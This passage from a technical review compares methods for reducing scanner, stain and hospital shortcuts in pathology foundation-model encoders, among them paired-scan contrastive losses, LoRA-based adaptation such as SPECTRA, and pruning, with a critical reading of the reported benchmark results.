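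Rescaling the features can also reduce reliance on a shortcut, and it needs no group labels. Linear classifiers usually train with a penalty on the sum of their squared weights. Suppose a site feature has a standard deviation of 5 and a cancer feature has a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.2 on the site feature changes the scores as much as a weight of 1 on the cancer feature, but the penalties are 0.04 and 1. The classifier can therefore use the site at a twenty-fifth of the cost. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the penalty is in general proportional to

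$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where λ<sub>k</sub> is the variance of the features along direction *k* and *v<sub>k</sub>* measures how strongly that direction affects the scores. Whitening, which LEACE uses as an intermediate step, sets every variance to 1 and so removes the discount for high-variance directions. The classifier can still use the site, but no longer gets it cheaply.

Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. When Holstege and colleagues combined it with last-layer retraining on balanced data, only Waterbirds showed a significant further gain. They caution that whitening helps only if the shortcut lies in a high-variance direction. Hospital differences in pathology seem plausibly to meet that condition, since they often determine which tiles an encoder places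 close together. However, the experiments did not include pathology.

### When the last layer cannot repair the features

A medical test gave weaker support to the claim that adequate features are already present. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch on the patient's skin, while none of the malignant ones did. To create examples of malignant lesions with patches, they pasted patches into malignant images used for retraining and testing.

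| Test group | Ordinary training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining greatly improved the detection of malignant lesions but also produced more false alarms among benign lesions without a patch. Patches still seemed to affect the predictions, since the retrained model was more accurate on both benign and malignant lesions when a patch was present. The old shortcut could explain this for benign lesions, but it would have lowered accuracy on malignant ones. One possible explanation is that the pasted patches looked different from real ones and the new layer learned to use the difference.

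Le and colleagues also examined individual features. Some responded only to the lesion, and the new layer could keep these while dropping those that responded only to the patch. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The new layer kept some of these mixed features because it can only reweight features, not split them. This evidence comes from maps of which image regions activate a feature, and the researchers acknowledge that such maps can be inaccurate.

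Useful information can also disappear before it reaches the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A hospital that archived only the encoder's final output could not do this.

### Learning from two scans of the same slide

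Group DRO and balanced data need examples of rare combinations of hospital and diagnosis. A laboratory can instead scan the same slide on two scanners, which produces two images of the same tissue with the same correct diagnosis. Any difference between the model's outputs for the two images must then come from the scanning. Scanning every slide twice is extra work, but only the training slides need it.

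A contrastive loss can use such pairs. It rewards a network for giving similar features to a matching pair and different features to other pairs. A common version, called InfoNCE, starts from one tile, the anchor, and compares it with one matching tile and several non-matching ones:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

Here *s*⁺ is the similarity between the anchor and its match, *s<sub>j</sub>*⁻ is its similarity to the *j*th non-matching tile, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

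Suppose τ is 0.1, the match shows the same tissue on another scanner, and five non-matching tiles show other patients' tissue on the anchor's scanner. If the features mostly reflect the scanner, the match might have a similarity to the anchor of 0.6 and the other tiles 0.7, which gives a loss of about 2.7. If the features mostly reflect the tissue, the similarities might be 0.9 and 0.3, and the loss falls to about 0.01. Features that reflect the scanner increase the loss because they make the non-matching tiles more similar to the anchor.

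The non-matching tiles also prevent a trivial solution. If the loss only pulled matching tiles together, a network could satisfy it by giving every tile the same features.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, used a contrastive loss called ScanGen while training models to predict EGFR mutations, which are relevant to lung cancer treatment. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a small three-layer network after it on two streams of data. One contains 1,144 public slides with known mutation status, which are used to learn the prediction task. The other contains 54 specimens that the team had scanned on six scanners, with one scanner used at two magnifications. ScanGen pulls together features of the same specimen from different scanners, and pushes apart features of different specimens from the same scanner if they are too close.

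The second stream needs no mutation labels, so a laboratory could use paired scans without annotations for the task. The comparison models also had the small network, but it was trained only to predict the mutation. The table shows results on 224 other specimens, and its last column gives the model's average variation between scanners.

| Encoder | AUROC for the mutation | Variation between scanners |
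|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 → 0.768 | 0.389 → 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 → 0.744 | 0.401 → 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 → 0.758 | 0.443 → 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 → 0.770 | 0.450 → 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 → 0.835 | 0.324 → 0.215 |

ScanGen reduced the variation by 8 to 69% and increased the AUROC for all five encoders. The AUROC gains are small for a test set of this size, but they are consistent, so the loss is unlikely to have done much harm. The measure of variation is less reliable than it looks because it divides the spread of the model's raw scores for each specimen by the absolute value of their average. Raw scores can be positive or negative, so a specimen near the decision boundary has an average near zero and can dominate the result.

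Carloni and colleagues also varied how many scanners supplied the pairs. Using pairs from three scanners reduced the variation by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The worst combinations of scanners often included two similar models from the same manufacturer, while the best always included scanners from different manufacturers.

### A penalty on the final score

A model can give different diagnoses even when the tile features are similar. If a scanner changes a feature by 0.01 and the last layer multiplies that feature by 100, the score changes by 1. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, by a team led from Oslo University Hospital, therefore combines a contrastive loss with a penalty on differences between the final scores.

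The Oslo team aligned two scans of each training slide so that every tile in one had a counterpart covering the same tissue in the other. The tiles pass through a frozen encoder and then a small network with three layers. The model combines the resulting tile features in a weighted average, with weights that it learns, and computes a score for the slide. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda L_{\text{embedding}} + \lambda L_{\text{score}}$$

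The embedding loss is the InfoNCE loss described above, with five non-matching tiles from the anchor's scanner. The score loss is the average squared difference between the scores for the two scans.

Paired scans avoid the main difficulty with concept erasure. Every patient is imaged on both scanners, so the share of patients with a poor outcome is the same on each, and the model can learn to ignore the scanner without ignoring the disease. An eraser fitted on the same pairs would also have this advantage, so part of the benefit may come from the data rather than the loss.

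The experiments used 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients and eight encoders. The first task was to predict survival in early-stage colorectal cancer. The team trained models on four patient cohorts, chose their settings on a fifth and tested them on a sixth. The training images came from two scanners and the test images from five. For some patients, another laboratory also prepared and scanned a second tissue section. This is a demanding test, although the five main test scanners also produced the images used to choose the settings.

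The main measure of robustness was inconsistency, which is the typical spread of a patient's scores across scans divided by the spread of scores across all patients and scans. Dividing by the overall spread prevents a model from looking robust just because it gives almost everyone the same score.

Adding the robustness losses reduced inconsistency for all eight encoders. The paper's text gives averages of about 0.25 to 0.52 before and below 0.2 after, while its supplementary table gives 0.31 to 0.65 before and 0.13 to 0.23 after, a reduction of 54 to 69% depending on the encoder. According to the text, models built on Hibou-L, the least robust encoder, gave the same prediction for two scans of a patient only about 80% of the time without these losses. With them, agreement exceeded 95% for every encoder except Hibou-L and Phikon-v2. The models ranked patients by risk at least as well as before.

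The small network after the encoder seems to have learned to filter out scanner differences. Training with the robustness losses made features of the same patient's scans more similar in every layer of this network, and features of different patients from the same scanner less similar. This filtering can work for new patients because the encoders represent scanners consistently. A linear probe trained on one cohort identified the scanner in another with at least 98.6% accuracy.

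The second task was to predict from the primary tumour whether an early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With the robustness losses, Virchow2's AUROC on Dutch patients rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Its agreement between scans rose from 83% to 97% according to the text, though the supplementary table gives the starting value as 80%. The number of encoders with an average AUROC above 0.7 rose from one (Hibou-L) to all eight.

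The gain in AUROC needs more caution than the gain in agreement. The test set had only 290 patients. There was no separate cohort for choosing λ, and the paper does not make clear which data the team used instead. If they chose λ on the test patients, the reported improvement would be somewhat too large. The Dutch slides also came from the same two scanners as most of the training images, so this task did not test performance on new scanners.

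### How strong should the penalty be?

Raising λ made the models steadily more consistent, but beyond a certain point it lowered their accuracy. The score loss helps explain this, because a model can reduce it to zero by giving every slide the same score. As λ grows, the classification loss can do less to prevent that.

For each encoder, the Oslo team tried 28 values of λ from 0 to 1,000, with 20 training runs for each. The best value ranged across encoders from 20 to 150 for survival and from 7.5 to 150 for lymph nodes. For the same encoder, it also changed with the task, from 40 to 100 for UNI and from 25 to 7.5 for Hibou-L. Users therefore cannot just copy a published value, and the team concludes that users will often need a separate dataset to choose their own.

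The choice also depends on how much accuracy a user would give up for consistency. For survival prediction, the team maximised the concordance index (the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order) minus 0.627 times the inconsistency. Reducing inconsistency by 0.1 therefore makes up for a loss of about 0.06 in the concordance index. A company selling to many hospitals might accept a trade-off that a hospital with a single scanner would reject.

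### Is the score penalty responsible for the gain?

*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* claims much larger gains with two scanners than Carloni and colleagues achieved with six, and attributes them to the score penalty. The two teams calculate improvement differently. With H-Optimus-0, Carloni and colleagues reduced variation from 0.324 to 0.215, which they report as a 34% fall. With the same encoder, the Oslo team reduced inconsistency in the survival task from 0.424 to 0.164. They divide the old value by the new one and subtract 1, which gives a 159% improvement. Calculated the way Carloni and colleagues do it, the fall is 61%.

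The Oslo result is still better, but the comparison spans different cancers, tasks, datasets and measures of variation. The Oslo study also always gave the two robustness losses equal weight and had no run with only one of them, so it can't show how much the score penalty contributed. Small feature differences can grow in the last layer, but these experiments do not show how often this happens.

The Oslo team also acknowledges that it tested only one way of combining tiles into a slide score and that both tasks concerned colorectal cancer. The researchers suggest that laboratories without paired scans could use artificially altered copies, but expect these to work less well than real scans. They used colour-distorted copies in the lymph-node task when a slide had only one scan, but did not test such copies on their own. Several of the researchers own shares in DoMore Diagnostics, and two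 work for the company.

### Training the encoder as well

Both pathology experiments kept the encoder frozen. Fine-tuning updates the encoder and the task model together, which could help if the frozen features lack information required for the task. The same kind of contrastive loss can also update an encoder independently of any task, as in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

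Ordinary fine-tuning can damage useful pretrained features, a problem called feature distortion. Suppose a pretrained encoder adds two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with a weight of 1 on each, and the correct output is their sum. The task model multiplies this feature by a number *v*. In the training data *x*₂ is always 0, perhaps because it varies only on scanners that the training data doesn't include. The right solution is to set *v* to 1 and leave the encoder unchanged.

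Fine-tuning starts with an untrained task model, so let *v* begin at 0. The early errors change both *v* and the encoder's weight on *x*₁. With small steps, these settle at about 0.79 and 1.27, whose product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly. The weight on *x*₂ never changes because *x*₂ is always 0 in the training data. On a new scanner where *x*₂ is 1 and *x*₁ is 0, the model outputs 0.79, but the correct answer is 1.

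Two remedies from 2022 address this problem, and both predate most of the encoders discussed here. LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) first trains the task model with the encoder frozen, then updates both. In the example, *v* reaches 1 in the first stage, so no errors remain to change the encoder in the second. With real data, some errors remain, so LP-FT usually reduces the distortion but doesn't prevent it entirely.

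WiSE-FT averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. It was designed for models such as CLIP, which can classify images without training on the task. An encoder that can't do this first needs a task model, such as a linear probe. In the example, averaging the fine-tuned model equally with the correct probed model gives an output of 0.89 on the new scanner and 1.01 on the training data. Other proportions keep the result closer to one model or the other.

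| Method | Encoder weight on *x*₁ | *v* | Output on training data | Output on new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| LP-FT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WiSE-FT, equal average | 1.14 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

Neither LP-FT nor weight averaging removes a shortcut. If the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, the probe in the first stage of LP-FT will learn to predict the diagnosis from the hospital, and fine-tuning will start from that probe. Weight averaging has a similar limitation when both models rely on the hospital.

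Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what happens to an encoder when the training data do contain a shortcut. In their mathematical model, a genuine feature and a shortcut both predict the label, each with some noise. The trained model gives the genuine feature a share α of the weight:

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{shortcut}}^2}{\eta_{\text{genuine}}^2 + \eta_{\text{shortcut}}^2}$$

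where each η² is the variance of the noise. If the variance is 1 for the genuine feature and 4 for the shortcut, α is 0.8. If the two are reversed, α is only 0.2.

Suppose the encoder passes on only this mixture. A new last layer can restore the genuine signal to full strength by dividing the mixture by α, but this also scales up the shortcut. The shortcut ends up with a weight of 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second, so last-layer retraining works well after the first kind of training and badly after the second.

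Ye and colleagues' experiments on digit-and-picture images agreed with this model. Starting from ImageNet weights, they measured accuracy after last-layer retraining, with and without first training the encoder on the task. Training the encoder raised accuracy when the genuine feature was less noisy than the shortcut and lowered it when the genuine feature was noisier. They estimate that Waterbirds has no noise in the genuine feature and 5% in the shortcut, which makes it a favourable case for Kirichenko and colleagues' method.

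Pathology tasks probably differ in how noisy the genuine signal is. Experts can usually tell tumour from normal tissue, but a patient's survival depends on much that no slide shows. The scanner could therefore be a less noisy predictor of survival than the tissue if it closely tracks the outcome in the training data. Ye and colleagues propose learning some features without labels and freezing them before training the rest on the task, so that a misleading label cannot displace all the useful features.

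More recent work finds that updating the encoder can also help, at least when the training objective targets the worst group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than last-layer retraining did. The study suggests this is because group DRO could change the whole network. On one artificial dataset, an ordinary model misclassified nearly every example from the rare groups, while group DRO classified about half correctly but was less accurate on the common groups.

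That explanation remains uncertain. Kirichenko and colleagues found little difference between the two methods on most of their benchmarks, and they cite later work in which features from ordinary training were about as good as those from group DRO. A developer considering fine-tuning can check its effect as Ye and colleagues did, by fitting the same linear classifier on balanced data before and after updating the encoder. If accuracy on the rare groups drops, fine-tuning has made the features worse for the task.

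## Can the encoder be made robust without pretraining it again?

Training task models with a robustness loss has to be repeated for each new task. Kauffmann and colleagues doubt that this is sustainable when many people build on the same encoder, and they argue for correcting the encoder itself. They also point out that a flaw can persist long after it is discovered, because pretraining is expensive and developers release new versions only occasionally.

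Pruning and short further training can both correct an existing encoder with less compute than pretraining it again. Pruning removes the parts that respond to an unwanted cue, and further training makes the encoder less sensitive to it. After either change, users have to extract their stored features again.

### Pruning CLIP's response to text

Kauffmann and colleagues studied a version of CLIP that is a convolutional network. Each layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that each show where a certain pattern occurs in the image. In one early layer, the researchers removed the maps that responded most to text, so later layers no longer received them. They then repeated the test in which a logo in every truck image had lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP.

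| Encoder | Original images | Logo in every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP after pruning | 85.2% | 85.0% |

Pruning reduced the loss from 4.5 percentage points to 0.2 without lowering accuracy on the original images. Writing could be a legitimate clue for some of the eight vehicle types, such as police vans, but the classifier evidently had enough other clues.

This is only one task, however, and pruning may still have made the encoder worse at others. People also use CLIP on images in which text matters, such as shop signs, and a pruned encoder would probably do worse on these. The main results also don't include a pruned PubMedCLIP, so it is unclear whether pruning would have reduced the COVID-19 classifier's false alarms.

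Two of Kauffmann's co-authors earlier helped develop another pruning method, EGEM, which uses a clean subset of the data to decide what to remove. BIFOLD reports that EGEM made errors from distracting features much less likely, but the researchers still wanted to avoid damaging useful neurons.

Such damage is easiest to avoid when a few feature maps carry the cue and little else. That may be roughly true of text, but a different stain changes the colour of the whole image and so probably affects most of the early maps. In Rahbar's brain-scan experiment, removing the site directions from every level of the encoder ruined the segmentation.

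Kauffmann and colleagues also dealt with a cue that covered the whole image. Their detector of manufacturing defects relied on very fine detail, which disappeared when the resizing software changed. Blurring every image beforehand raised the F1 score under the new software from 0.80 to 0.93, because the defects remained visible after blurring. Pathology has no equally simple filter, because the stain also makes the tissue visible.

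### Low-rank adapters

Further training can change how an encoder combines cues instead of deleting whole parts of it. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which means hundreds of millions of weights in most pathology encoders, and can distort useful features. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change. Researchers developed it for large language models, but it works on any network whose layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

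$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose *W* is 1,024 × 1,024, or about 1.05 million weights. If *B* is 1,024 × 32 and *A* is 32 × 1,024, the adapter has rank 32 and only 65,536 weights, a sixteenth as many as *W*. *B* normally starts at zero, so the adapted encoder is identical to the original when training begins. After training, developers can add *BA* to *W*, which keeps the encoder the same size and speed as the original.

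An adapter can do the same thing as concept erasure, but inside the encoder. Suppose the vector *u*, of length 1, is the direction in a layer's input that encodes the scanner. Setting *B* to −*Wu* and *A* to *u*ᵀ gives

$$W'x = W(x - u\,u^{\top}x)$$

so the layer ignores everything along *u*. This adapter has rank 1. An adapter of rank 32 could suppress up to 32 directions or replace them with other information, and separate adapters can do this in every layer. But the low rank only limits how much each layer can change. Which information the encoder gives up depends on the training objective.

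### How SPECTRA trains on matched tiles

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presents SPECTRA, which combines LoRA with a contrastive loss. Unlike Carloni and colleagues' ScanGen, SPECTRA changes the encoder itself and uses no diagnostic labels, so the resulting encoder is not tied to any task.

It does need images of the same tissue under different conditions. These come from PLISM, a public dataset built to isolate the effects of staining and scanning. Its creators cut neighbouring sections from a block containing 46 types of human tissue, stained them with 13 protocols and scanned them on seven scanners. This produced 91 slide images, one for each combination of stain and scanner. SPECTRA uses a version that the company Owkin aligned and cut into tiles at the same 16,278 locations in every image.

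Tiles that differ only in scanner show the same physical section, while tiles that differ in stain come from neighbouring sections with similar structure but not exactly the same cells. The developers trained on five scanners and ten stains, which form 50 combinations, and kept two scanners and three stains for testing.

For each training step, the software picks two combinations of scanner and stain at random, then 900 locations, and loads a tile of each location from both combinations. It compares each tile from the first combination with all 900 from the second, and only the tile showing the same location counts as a match. It then does the same in the other direction. The loss is a version of InfoNCE.

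In ordinary contrastive training, recognising the scanner and stain can rule out many candidates, but here it rules out none because all 900 have the same scanner and stain.

Encoding the scanner also has a cost. Suppose a share ρ of each feature vector's squared length describes the scanner and stain, and the rest describes the tissue. All vectors have length 1. The similarity between tile *i* from combination *a* and tile *j* from combination *b* is then

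$$s_{ij} = \rho\,\langle c_a, c_b\rangle + (1-\rho)\,\langle t_i, t_j\rangle$$

where *c* stands for the condition and *t* for the tissue. The first term is the same for every candidate and cancels out of the loss. The second becomes smaller as ρ grows, so the match stands out less.

For instance, suppose the tissue similarity is 1 for the match and 0 for every wrong candidate. At SPECTRA's temperature of 0.07, the loss is about 0.0006 if the features describe only tissue, and 0.54 if half of their squared length describes the scanner and stain.

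This argument doesn't guarantee a robust encoder. SPECTRA computes the loss on the outputs of two small extra networks, which the developers discard after training. These networks could learn to filter out information about the scanner while the encoder continues to encode it. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the encoder itself has changed.

The experiments support some parts of the design better than others. Phikon-v2's robustness index rose from 0.802 to 0.824 when the developers reduced the number of conditions per batch from 24 to two and kept the batch size fixed, but they ran only one training run per setting. They also gave extra weight to wrong candidates from the same tissue type in one part of the loss and left them out of the other. This made no clear difference to the index for four of five encoders and lowered classification scores in 14 of 15 comparisons. The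 developers didn't compare LoRA with training all the weights.

### What SPECTRA improved

SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven encoders in the experiment, by 0.048 to 0.366. The table shows the average index over PathoROB's TCGA, lymph-node and oesophageal tiles. It also shows the average AUROC on 38 tasks from CPTAC, an American collection of cancer slides, and the calibration error on THUNDER, a suite of tile-level tests.

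| Encoder | Robustness index | AUROC on CPTAC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.649 → 0.687 | 3.8% → 3.9% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 0.660 → 0.678 | 5.8% → 4.4% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.675 → 0.698 | 3.9% → 4.5% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.664 → 0.690 | 2.9% → 3.8% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.673 → 0.690 | 4.0% → 3.5% |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 0.661 → 0.684 | 4.5% → 4.0% |
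| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.679 → 0.688 | 4.0% → 4.5% |

The least robust encoders gained the most, and six of the seven ended with an index close to 0.9. Phikon-v2's index on the lymph-node tiles rose from 0.02 to 0.78.

However, the developers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. They planned 500 steps, measured the index every 50 steps, and kept an early version of the encoder whose index was within 0.007 of the best value reached before improvement stalled. They acknowledge that this makes the reported gains optimistic. The bias from choosing among a few versions is probably small compared with the gains, because three separate runs with the same encoder ended within about 0.014 of one another. But the developers also used the index to compare batch layouts and adapter sizes, so the whole method may work better on PathoROB than on other tests.

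In all 21 runs, the selected version came from steps 100 to 200, while the learning rate was still rising to its planned maximum. By then, the encoder had been trained on at most 360,000 tiles, less than a thousandth of the number in Phikon-v2's pretraining set. Such a short update seems more likely to have changed how strongly the encoder represents information it already captured than to have added much new biological information.

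The other benchmarks were not used to choose the versions. One measured how often a tile's nearest neighbour among 256 candidates was the same location under another scanner or stain, using combinations absent from training. Across scanners, the share of correct matches rose from 75–98%, depending on the encoder, to over 99% for all seven encoders. Across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The locations had appeared in training, so these results are evidence about new scanners and stains but not about new tissue.

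The CPTAC results are better evidence of general usefulness, because the tasks include mutations, tumour grades and immune classes in several cancers. The average AUROC rose for every encoder by more than the variation between training runs. On HEST, a benchmark for predicting gene activity from tissue images, the average correlation between predicted and measured activity also rose for all seven encoders, by 0.002 to 0.017. But of 63 combinations of encoder and prediction task, 42 improved and 21 got worse.

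### What got worse

The largest consistent loss was on TCGA-uniform, a THUNDER dataset with 32 classes. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. The developers suggest that the original encoders may have benefited from a shortcut. Each source code in TCGA stands for one institution and one cancer type, so recognising the source reveals the cancer type. Their other explanation is that SPECTRA may have removed useful biological information.

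PathoROB's own TCGA tiles offer a partial check, because the hospital doesn't predict the cancer type there. The share of a tile's neighbours that belonged to its own class still fell by 0.01 to 0.03 for every encoder. Losing a hospital shortcut wouldn't obviously cause this drop, so SPECTRA may have removed a little biological information. But slides of one cancer from one hospital can also share finer traits, such as having been stained in the same run, and balancing the hospitals doesn't rule out shortcuts based on those traits.

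The method could remove biological information, because training treats tiles from neighbouring sections as matches even where their cells differ. This encourages the encoder to ignore small but real differences. PLISM comes from a single institution, and the developers didn't compare it with other matched datasets.

Calibration also got worse for four of the seven encoders. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and the calibration error measures the average departure from this. For three of the four (Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h), the error rose by more than the variation between runs. Two small breast cancer datasets produced the largest increases. On one of them, with only 132 test images, UNI2-h's calibration error rose from 8.4% to 23.4%. Without the other dataset, the average calibration error rises only for Midnight-12k and UNI2-h.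 Users can recalibrate a task model on labelled examples, but a user who swaps encoders and keeps the old confidence threshold may be misled.

### Phaet, Mascaret and the missing recipe

Filiot and colleagues adapted ten encoders, including five of SPECTRA's seven, and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. They released two of the adapted encoders, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k).

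Filiot and colleagues repeated their clustering test with Phaet's features on the lymph-node tiles from Utrecht, Nijmegen and three other Dutch hospitals. The clusters' agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and their agreement with the presence of tumour rose from 0.00 to 0.67. They report that none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the adaptation, so this tests robustness at new sites.

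The same approach worked less well for the older Phikon. Its index on these tiles rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, so the hospital still outweighed the tissue in about three-quarters of its informative pairs.

According to SPECTRA's developers, as of September 2026 Filiot and colleagues had not released their training code or described their training objective, data, image pairs or settings. Other researchers can test Phaet and Mascaret, but they can't check how the adaptation works or apply it to another encoder. SPECTRA's code is public, as are adapted weights for some encoders.

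The two methods produced similar scores on the five encoders they share. Each value in the table comes from the team that adapted the encoder.

| Encoder | Index: SPECTRA | Index: Filiot and colleagues | HEST: SPECTRA | HEST: Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.836 | 0.806 | 0.391 | 0.394 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.908 | 0.924 | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| Virchow2 | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.409 | 0.414 |
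| H-Optimus-0 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.423 | 0.429 |
| UNI2-h | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.424 | 0.429 |

Filiot and colleagues got slightly higher HEST scores every time. With two sets of results, the gains are less likely to depend on a quirk of one team's training or evaluation, though both teams used the same benchmarks.

### Was there really no trade-off?

Filiot and colleagues report a 43% increase in overall performance, with "no observed trade-off" between robustness and performance. The 43% appears to be a change in ranks, not scores. They ranked all 20 encoders, ten original and ten adapted, on HEST, THUNDER and Patho-Bench, and added each encoder's three ranks. The paper gives no formula for the percentage, but adaptation reduced an encoder's total rank by 42.5% on average.

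Ranks can greatly exaggerate small differences. Suppose ten encoders score 50.0, 50.1 and so on up to 50.9, and adaptation adds one point to each. The adapted encoders then take ranks 1 to 10 and the originals 11 to 20. Each encoder's score rises by about 2%, but its rank improves by 67% on average.

The actual scores rose by about 3%, much less than 43%. The average correlation on HEST rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 Patho-Bench tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. That 1.7-point gain on Patho-Bench moved UNI2-h from twelfth place to second.

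THUNDER's score is itself a sum of ranks on six tests. One of these measures resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a classifier. This is a different kind of robustness from stability across hospitals. All ten adapted encoders became more resistant, and this test accounts for about 60% of the total improvement in THUNDER ranks. Without it, adaptation would have left UNI2-h's rank sum unchanged and worsened those of Phikon, H0-mini and AquaViT (an internal encoder at Waiv).

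Some results got worse. H0-mini lost about one percentage point on each of THUNDER's three classification tests, and GenBio-PathFM's average on HEST fell from 0.420 to 0.418. Calibration error rose for five of the ten encoders. UNI2-h's AUROC fell from 0.666 to 0.638 on one Patho-Bench task, predicting whether a breast cancer has the HER2 marker. Filiot and colleagues mention the losses of H0-mini and GenBio-PathFM among the study's limitations.

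Their claim therefore holds for the Patho-Bench averages, which rose for all ten encoders, but not for every benchmark or task. Even so, the encoders became much more robust while most averages rose slightly, which is evidence that removing scanner information need not remove much biological information. Filiot and colleagues suggest that scanner information acts as noise for the task model, so reducing it makes the biological signal easier to learn.

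### Does the correction have to happen inside the encoder?

Filiot and colleagues first found evidence that the encoder might not need pretraining again. Using the PLISM dataset, they plotted H-Optimus-0's features for the same colorectal cancer tissue imaged on different scanners. Each scanner's points formed a cloud of similar shape but in a different position, as if the scanner had only shifted the features. If so, subtracting the shift would be enough to remove the scanner's effect.

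They next tested earlier stages of the encoder on SCORPION, another public dataset, which contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. The test was to match a tile from one scanner to the same tile from the other scanners, among many candidates that included almost identical neighbouring tiles. The original H-Optimus-0 matched tiles reliably only in its last few processing blocks, while the adapted version reached the same level about eight blocks earlier. The adapted version's final score for how highly the correct tiles ranked was about 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the original.

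Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting the final features can reduce the scanner shift but can't remove it entirely. Their experiment shows that their training changed the encoder at many depths, but it doesn't establish that such deep changes were necessary. To test that, they would have needed to correct the original encoder's final features and run the same matching task.

### Adaptation without matched scans

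Building the PLISM and SCORPION datasets required scanning the same tissue repeatedly. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead tried strong artificial alterations of the training images. They used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each set of weights into a length and a direction. The low-rank matrices change the direction, and training adjusts the length separately.

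Bøe and colleagues first tested existing pathology encoders on three datasets and found that performance dropped on external data and that the features often revealed which dataset an image came from. Models trained with the adapter showed fewer signs of this, but they conclude only that the adapted features "may" be more robust across domains. Artificial alterations can only prepare an encoder for variation their designers thought to imitate, and real scanners may differ in other ways.

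Distillation is another option. It trains a new encoder, the student, to reproduce the features of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher's features separate tiles from Utrecht and Nijmegen, a student that copies them will learn to separate the tiles too. To improve on the teacher, the student has to be given one version of a tile and trained to match the teacher's features for another version. Otherwise, the teacher must already be robust. Filiot and colleagues list this requirement and the computing cost as drawbacks of distillation.

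One of their ten encoders, H0-mini, is a small model distilled from H-Optimus-0. Before adaptation, H0-mini's robustness index was 0.814 and H-Optimus-0's was 0.811, so distillation preserved robustness by this measure but did not clearly improve it. Further training raised the index to 0.868 for H0-mini and 0.917 for H-Optimus-0. A laboratory that needs a small encoder might therefore get a more robust one by adapting the large model first and then distilling it, but neither Filiot and colleagues nor SPECTRA's developers report trying this.

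## What does each method need at a new hospital or in a new kind of clinical data?

An adapted encoder can process a slide from any hospital without information about its source. Other corrections may first need a site label, a set of samples, paired acquisitions or diagnoses, depending on what is new.

A new hospital may use a scanner and stain that the developers already covered, and differ only in its patients. A new scanner or staining protocol changes the images, even at a hospital that has used the model for years. A new modality, such as brain recordings instead of tissue slides, usually requires a different encoder, so corrections fitted to the old features no longer apply.

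| Method | New hospital, familiar scanner and stain | New scanner or stain | New modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction, ComBat | Site label, enough samples to estimate the site's shift | The same for each scanner or protocol | Site labels and samples from every site |
| LEACE | Usually nothing | Samples and site labels for refitting | Samples and site labels from several sites |
| Training on balanced groups | Usually nothing | Samples with task labels | Site and task labels |
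| Robustness loss on paired scans | Nothing | Nothing if the training scanners were varied enough, otherwise new pairs | Paired acquisitions and task labels |
| Adapted encoder | Nothing | Nothing if the training conditions were varied enough, otherwise new pairs | Usually paired acquisitions |

Site labels can hide a change in conditions. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) examined a collection in which Peking University had scanned children in three batches with the same scanner model and settings. The third batch still formed a distinct cluster in the features. A correction that treated the university as one site would have missed this difference.

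### Why a per-site correction is undefined at a new site

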